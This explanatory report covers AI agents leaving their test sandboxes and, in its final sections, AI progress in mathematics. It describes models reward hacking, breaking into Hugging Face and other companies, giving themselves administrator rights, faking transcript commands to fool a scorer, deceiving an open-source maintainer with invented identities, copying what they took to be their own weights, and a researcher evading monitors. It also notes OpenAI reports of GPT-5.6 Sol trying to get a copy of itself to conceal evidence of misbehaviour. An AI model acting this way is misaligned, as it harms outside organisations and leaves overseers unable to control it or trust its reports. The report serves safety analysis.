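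Tests of finished models fit this pattern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter that campaigns for regulation, agents cheated in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks, and METR's report documented 44 incidents of overreach, deception or both. METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

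Cheating can also make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

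Asking a model not to cheat doesn't reliably help. Rogero reproduces a METR test from 2025 in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat." It rose to 95% when METR asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. None of the wordings brought the rate below 70%.

Researchers disagree about whether better models cheat more. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that cheating generally increased with successive releases until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but cautions that the rates depend on how easy each task is to exploit. *SpecBench* (2026) found more reward hacking in less capable models. It also found that reward hacking could be greater on larger projects. Its measure of reward hacking never exceeded 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution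 was under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines.

The evidence on Anthropic's models is just as mixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested coding models on twenty tasks, concludes from its results for Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported earlier. But Rogero cites a June 2026 audit of the same model in which Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, judged that 63% of the model's successes on one benchmark came from finding a known solution. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can't look up a fix that nobody has published. A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped cheating.

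Reward hacking can lead to escape because the answers to a test are often stored outside the sandbox. An agent seeking a higher score, even one with no desire for freedom, may search its own files for the answers, then the internet, and then a system it has no permission to enter. Rogero found that agents often escalated in this way when testers blocked an easier route, in at least one case as far as cyberattacks on other organisations.

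The habit does not always stay confined to tests. Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that had learned to reward hack was also much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Anthropic reduced the effect by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that cheating no longer meant disobeying instructions. Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that researchers poorly understand why it works.

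### Talking a way out

Early arguments that an AI would be able to escape were mostly about persuasion. One proposal for controlling a very powerful AI was to run it on sealed hardware and let it exchange only text with its programmers. Yudkowsky thought a mind much smarter than a person could persuade someone to let it out of such an *AI box*, and in 2002 he tested the idea with people who doubted it.

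In these tests Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could let it out. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper kept the AI in, Yudkowsky had to pay $10 in the March game against Nathan Russell and $20 in the July game against David McFadzean. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. In a 2008 essay Yudkowsky wrote that he had later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two, and had then stopped.

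The rules, most of which Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, required the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The AI player could not offer real money, make real threats or trick the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words, and the gatekeeper had to keep talking. Yudkowsky meant the games to challenge the claim that there was *no chance* of persuading someone who had decided to say no. One genuine release refutes that claim for that person. If an ordinary human can persuade a gatekeeper, a far more persuasive machine presumably could too.

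Nobody outside the games can tell whether the releases were genuine in this sense, because the rules forbid both players to reveal what was said. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have given in to draw attention to the dangers of AI, which would not matter to someone guarding a real machine. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought people who read the winning argument would convince themselves it would not have worked on them. Even with transcripts, five games would be a small sample, and most of the volunteers were chosen for their interest in the subject. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

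Other people's games have not settled the matter. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and proposes changes to the rules. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper let the AI out. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a failed attempt to persuade a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter on that game said that a real gatekeeper could sleep on a good argument and discuss it with other people, which the game doesn't allow. That seems a serious limitation, since it removes the most obvious protection against being talked into something.

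The rules also excluded technical mistakes. An AI player could not win by escaping through a badly chosen internet connection or with the help of a careless night janitor. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about faulty sandboxes, which an agent could escape without persuading anybody.

### No drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. In their view, people have that drive because they evolved as social animals, and machines did not. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), writing that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

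Bostrom agrees with part of this. His *orthogonality thesis* says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and he warned against imagining human passions in machines. The disagreement is about what a system would do to achieve a harmless goal. In an online debate in 2019, the AI researcher Stuart Russell told LeCun that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is dead. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be stupid enough to give it foolish objectives and no safeguards.

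METR found that agents broke out of sandboxes and got around safeguards while working on ordinary tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. These results only partly support LeCun and Pinker, whose view implies that capable agents should respect their limits unless somebody builds in a hostile motive or makes an elementary design mistake. The absence of a drive to dominate was not enough to keep the agents inside, and LeCun expected too much of the safeguards.

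Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Unplugging it

Another common reply to predictions of escape is that people can keep a dangerous machine offline or switch it off. If so, escapes should happen only in careless tests and end as soon as someone intervenes.

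Complete isolation works because a computer with no connection to anything else cannot send files anywhere. But customers want agents that browse the web and work with other software, so testers have to give agents similar tools to see how they behave. Each connection makes the test more realistic and gives an agent another possible way out.

METR's evidence indicates that shutting agents down has also worked, but only when someone knows to do it. METR concluded that by early 2026 agents inside the large AI companies could plausibly start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

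That makes monitoring very important. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. For now, models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so their overseers can read the equivalent of those notes.

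### Only a text predictor

Once language models appeared, sceptics could also argue that a program that predicts the next word has no goals and therefore no reason to escape. On this view, a model might write a story about an AI breaking out, because people have written many, but it would not persistently look for ways around a barrier.

This was a fair description of early language models, but it is much less accurate for models trained with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its test tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of it with more reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. One pair of models can only suggest that the extra training caused the difference. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research in which versions of OpenAI's o3 learned that the program grading them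 rewarded something different from what their users or developers wanted. Versions from later in training more often chose what the grader rewarded.

A system can exploit a measure without wanting anything in the way a person does, and neither result shows that a model has such wants. In an older case, researchers trained an image-recognition system to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken each scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, though nobody would say it had a goal. The important question for someone running a sandbox is whether a system keeps trying other routes after one is blocked, and agents have done so.

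### What counts as escape

People use "escape" for anything from reading a file that was off limits for a task to running a copy of the model on somebody else's computers. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism but counts three major incidents of agents evading their sandboxes by early September 2026. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports unauthorised actions online during a British safety test. Readers can judge such reports better if they know what the agent reached and whether its developer could still stop it.

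| Outcome | What the agent does | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden access | Reads or changes something inside the test environment that is off limits, such as an answer key | Discard the result and repair the test |
| Sandbox escape | Reaches other systems belonging to the developer | Stop the agent and secure those systems |
| Unauthorised internet access | Uses a connection the testers thought was closed | Cut the connection, but not undo what the agent has already done online |
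| Intrusion | Enters another organisation's systems without permission | Stop the agent, but only help to repair the harm |
| Self-exfiltration | Copies its own weights to a computer the developer does not control | Try to find the copy, which the developer cannot simply switch off |

These don't always happen in order. If testers deliberately leave the internet connected, an agent can break into a company's computers without escaping its sandbox. Later ones aren't always worse either, because changing one important internal system could do more harm than briefly entering an outside one.

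Self-exfiltration differs from the other outcomes because an agent that leaves its sandbox usually leaves the model's weights behind. The agent's commands run on one computer, while the weights normally sit on others that the sandbox cannot read. When the developer stops the model, the commands stop too. To run independently of the developer, the agent would have to gain access to the weights, move them and find hardware powerful enough to run them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each occupy a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second.

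Omohundro's chess robot, which copies itself to other machines, belongs in the last row of the table. A rogue deployment of the kind METR studied would not need to copy itself to machines outside the company, because it could run on the company's own chips, using weights already there.

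## What AI systems did when they left their test environments

Before 2024, the case for expecting escapes rested on arguments and a few games like Yudkowsky's. Since then developers have reported real incidents, nearly all from cybersecurity tests. These tests are a likely place for the first escapes, because testers ask an agent to break into something, give it the tools and turn off the filters that would normally block it. Most of the tests are *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the agent has to get into a target computer and bring back a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof.

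### A broken test and a requested escape

The first widely discussed case was minor. OpenAI described it in September 2024 in the system card for its model o1, the safety report published with the model. An early version of o1 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, but the target computer had failed to start. The model searched the test network and found that a mistake by the testers had given it control over the systems running the exercise. It briefly tried to repair the target, then started a new copy set up to output the flag. The model stayed on the machine OpenAI had set aside for the test, and nobody was harmed. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but saw elements of instrumental convergence in it, since the model had responded to an impossible goal by acquiring more access.

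In the next well-known case, the escape was part of the task. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test in which a simulated user told an early internal version of the model to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher running the test. The computer could reach only a few approved services, but the model gained broad internet access and sent the researcher an unexpected email. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites.

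The model was following instructions when it escaped, so the escape is evidence of ability, and only the posting went beyond what it was told to do. Its weights were on a separate system, and Anthropic found that it had shown no ability to reach them or any internal service. Outside evaluators also gave an early version a harder test, in which it failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and up-to-date sandbox. In April, careful maintenance of the sandbox therefore still seemed enough to contain such a model.

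Anthropic also recorded a few dozen significant incidents in its staff's own use of the model, mostly with early versions. One version, asked to stop one evaluation job, stopped everyone else's similar jobs. Another edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic still considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest risk, because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less, which can outweigh its better behavior.

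### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a flag. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the most these models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards its customers' versions have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

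ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The agents had been finding ways to communicate since the spring, although they were not supposed to. OpenAI's technical report traces the habit to a training run on 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note on the service asking for a missing file. More agents found these notes and added their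 own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May, some agents were also reaching the internet.

In early July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the service, and OpenAI's security staff found that agents had given themselves administrator rights. The staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way onto the internet. One agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using a new message board.

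Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Over 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began took part in it.

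The attack began on 10 July, when an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents found flaws in Hugging Face's systems that let them read private data and then run their own commands. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of one system to having administrator-level access in several systems. They ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords for the company's cloud accounts and messaging platform. They also took over a workspace that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base.

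Agents divided up the work, and one of them issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. They developed words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but often interfered anyway. Most of the leading agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Much of the attack therefore seems to have ended because the agents' runs ended, before anyone intervened.

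The known harm was limited, given how much access the agents had. They obtained some private data, most of it related to security tests. They also proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but nobody merged it. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. A slightly different account, by Wijk and colleagues, fits the evidence better. Within hours of starting the new board, agents had worked out from public information how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read ExploitGym's research paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check *how* they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

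OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the second day and received full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The same aim led some agents to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, all small and obvious trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning mentioned fooling the scorer but never fooling people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but the technique is less reassuring because people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done.

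Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unethical, so they did not simply misunderstand the rules. One agent held off running unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Refusals were rare among the agents using the board, but a few did refuse to take part, and some even took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data.

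### How long it took OpenAI to notice

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's own account gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
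| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had administrator rights | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
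| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face, and made the incident public the next day |

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face. Agents had been attacking that network since 13 July and had gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when it asked the company to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face might have worked this out anyway, because its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI machine in their evidence.

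OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the records and concluded that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the standard instructions and software from its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The company responsible reached both findings with hindsight, but the first is easy to believe because the agents wrote very openly about their plans.

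Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the material they studied was from 7 July or later, the period Fortune (2026) gives for the whole assignment. The investigation did not cover the missed warnings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own network or the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say any important removals are marked. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

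They needed that access because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-parts long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although it was one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than their explanations of why the agents acted as they did.

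### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. It found a fourth case in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

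One outside company had built all the exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, so the models could reach the internet without having to break out of anything. They also had no instructions about which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
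| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
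| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped |

Mythos 5 went to the most trouble. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found a free email provider that didn't ask for one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

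The victims noticed no sooner than OpenAI had. Anthropic initially reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The earliest of those three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the one from January.

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of *alignment*, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intended. Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation, as its instructions implied. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, admitting it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

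Anthropic changed its mind after experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

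The research model had originally stopped, which had seemed to show that newer models behaved better, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added them.

These results cast some doubt on OpenAI's confidence in monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tried similar monitors on its own incidents, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated. Monitors that watched for dangerous actions as they happened did better.

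### The British test, and incidents at Meta and Google

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running its own cybersecurity exercise when the news about OpenAI broke. It gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

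In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm. It says this was not a sandbox escape, because the agents had permission to use the internet and never tried to break into AISI's other systems.

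The deception went further than in Anthropic's four cases, where Claude never tried to hide what it had done. Some of the misbehavior occurred in runs that AISI had set up incorrectly, so that the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that the software site was probably "genuinely real". It seems to have decided all the same that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI called its own evidence mixed and could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. In Anthropic's experiments, stronger signs of reality hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, so mistaking reality for a simulation may not have been the main reason for its behaviour in the British test either.

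Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Four developers have now had such incidents, so carelessness at any one company doesn't explain them well.

### How often models go out of bounds

A handful of incidents is too few to tell how often models behave like this or whether newer ones are better, so researchers have to test different models in the same situation many times. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

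In other scenarios, the model could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, or it faced a situation modelled on part of the attack on Hugging Face. Of the models Anthropic tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave its sandbox or to act against parties outside the exercise.

Rates like these are hard to interpret if a model suspects that it is taking a test. A model might behave well only because it thinks somebody is watching. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and never misbehaves in those, but goes out of bounds in 30% of the others. Its measured rate would be

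0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 30% = 3%

In real work, where it had no reason to suspect a test, its rate could be 30%.

A model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated can also raise the measured rate of harmful actions. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that attacks a computer it believes is fake might not attack a real one. In a separate test of how often models twist evidence to suit themselves, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of Anthropic's production models, so some of the improvement is probably real. It is unknown how much of it would carry over to situations the models believe are real.

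### Accident, warning or publicity

People who play down the Hugging Face incident usually point to the agents' motives or to the quality of the sandbox. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a blog post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called it "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In his view, the security practices of the past thirty years still determine how such cases end.

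Weak safeguards and containment explain much of what happened. Every serious incident took place with safeguards switched off, and most involved a mistake in the set-up. Ordinary precautions also limited the damage. The site that hosted Mythos 5's malicious package removed it automatically, and an attentive maintainer stopped the attack in the British test. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Weak containment also doesn't explain why hundreds of them then attacked another company, often after writing that they shouldn't. According to CyberScoop's report on the company's findings, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

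OpenAI may have written its first statement partly as advertising, but that is no reason to doubt the attack. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and a company that sells AI can benefit from making its models sound powerful. But Hugging Face had announced the attack before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI also paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August, a delay it would be unlikely to accept just for publicity.

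OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to accept the implications. The phrase seems justified as a description of the agents' ability to get around controls and their disregard of limits, both of which appeared in several models from different companies. The incidents are much weaker evidence that models want freedom or power for themselves, because nearly everything the agents did was aimed at finishing a task or passing a test.

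### The incidents and the old predictions

The agents at OpenAI behaved much like Omohundro's chess robot, except that they were trying to raise a test score rather than win games. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and collect credentials that might be useful to the group later.

The agents showed less self-preservation than Omohundro expected. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs so that others could learn from the results, and some agents had the job of recruiting volunteers. Many volunteers had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would reject their answers anyway. Bostrom's qualification also applies here, since software that exists in many copies has little reason to protect any one of them.

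Persuading people mattered less than Vinge and Yudkowsky had expected. The most serious known attempt to persuade a person, in the British test, failed. Agents were much easier to persuade, as with the agent that accepted "GO" from a stranger. In the old debate about whether a human gatekeeper could hold out against a clever machine, people said little about machines persuading each other.

No documented incident has involved self-exfiltration, the most extreme form of escape. The closest cases come from staged tests. In 2024 Apollo Research let o1 discover that its developers planned to replace it, and in about 2% of runs it tried to copy fake files that it took to be its own weights. Anthropic reported in July that none of the models in its first three incidents had exfiltrated itself. OpenAI's published timeline of the Hugging Face incident doesn't include any copying of weights either,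 but by 19 July the agents had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and had reached secret credentials stored in its cloud. That was after the last day the outside investigators were allowed to examine, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the period when the agents had the most access to its systems.

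## Matching experts on hard problems with checkable answers

Mathematics is the best field for checking the prediction that machines would match human experts, because people made numerical forecasts of what AI would achieve there, and many of the results were known by December 2026. Nearly all of those forecasters expected much slower progress than occurred.

### What forecasters expected

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students attempt six hard problems over two days. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been to the Olympiad, discussed whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded that Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. Christiano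 put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem of the year at 4%. He thought a gold medal depended more on luck, because four or five solutions can be enough and some of the problems might suit a machine.

The two men staked credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky's forecast would have given the result twice the probability that Christiano's did. If it didn't, Christiano's would have been slightly better:

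gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1

An observer who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if none did. Christiano agreed that a smaller change would be reasonable, since neither had thought hard about the question. Both considered gold unlikely, so the bet could only show whose forecast had been less wrong.

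AI researchers thought AI was much further from doing real mathematical research. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey.

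Todd also joined a forecasting panel in August 2025. He predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult problems with known answers, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw how soon AI would solve important open problems. According to Todd, he made the prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was proved right within about fifteen months. One success doesn't show that he is a good forecaster, but Marcus was badly wrong to dismiss the prediction.

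### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. According to OpenAI's description, reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Some readers questioned whether this met the exact terms of the bet, but the result clearly favoured Yudkowsky's forecast.

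Christiano had been right about the luck, though. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. FrontierMath was a better measure of later progress. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, so AI passed Todd's forecast for 2026 a year early and came close to his forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

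Mathematicians wrote the Olympiad and FrontierMath problems and already knew the answers. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls this the first time a language model had settled such a problem.

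On 8 September, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem for the first time. The problem concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed at some point becomes infinite within a finite time, and OpenAI's agents proved that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the proof, using an unreleased model. The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument.

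Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the agents ran for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Their combined running time was 880,000 hours, or about a century for a single agent running non-stop. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise.

Other people had already done much of the thinking. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years looking for ways to make fluid equations blow up by applying a carefully chosen outside force. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this approach with the help of language models. On 15 August they proved a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI tackled Navier-Stokes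 after learning about their method. OpenAI denies this, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives 1 September as the date the company started work on the problem. The dispute is about how much of the idea came from the AI, not whether the proof is correct.

OpenAI's proof also uses an outside force, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. The prize problem's wording allows one, but *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page proof of that version, again produced with a lot of help from AI. A day later, they had not released the numerical calculation it depends on. No one had received the prize by 3 December, and OpenAI says it will not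 seek it.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which Retraction Watch reported as solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz wrote that month that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People therefore did little beyond choosing the problems, but the model made no progress worth reporting on more than nine out of ten.

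### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a discovery whose timing nobody could predict. A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers are below any number x, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the formula's error grows no faster than roughly the square root of x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000, well below the square root of a trillion, which is a million.

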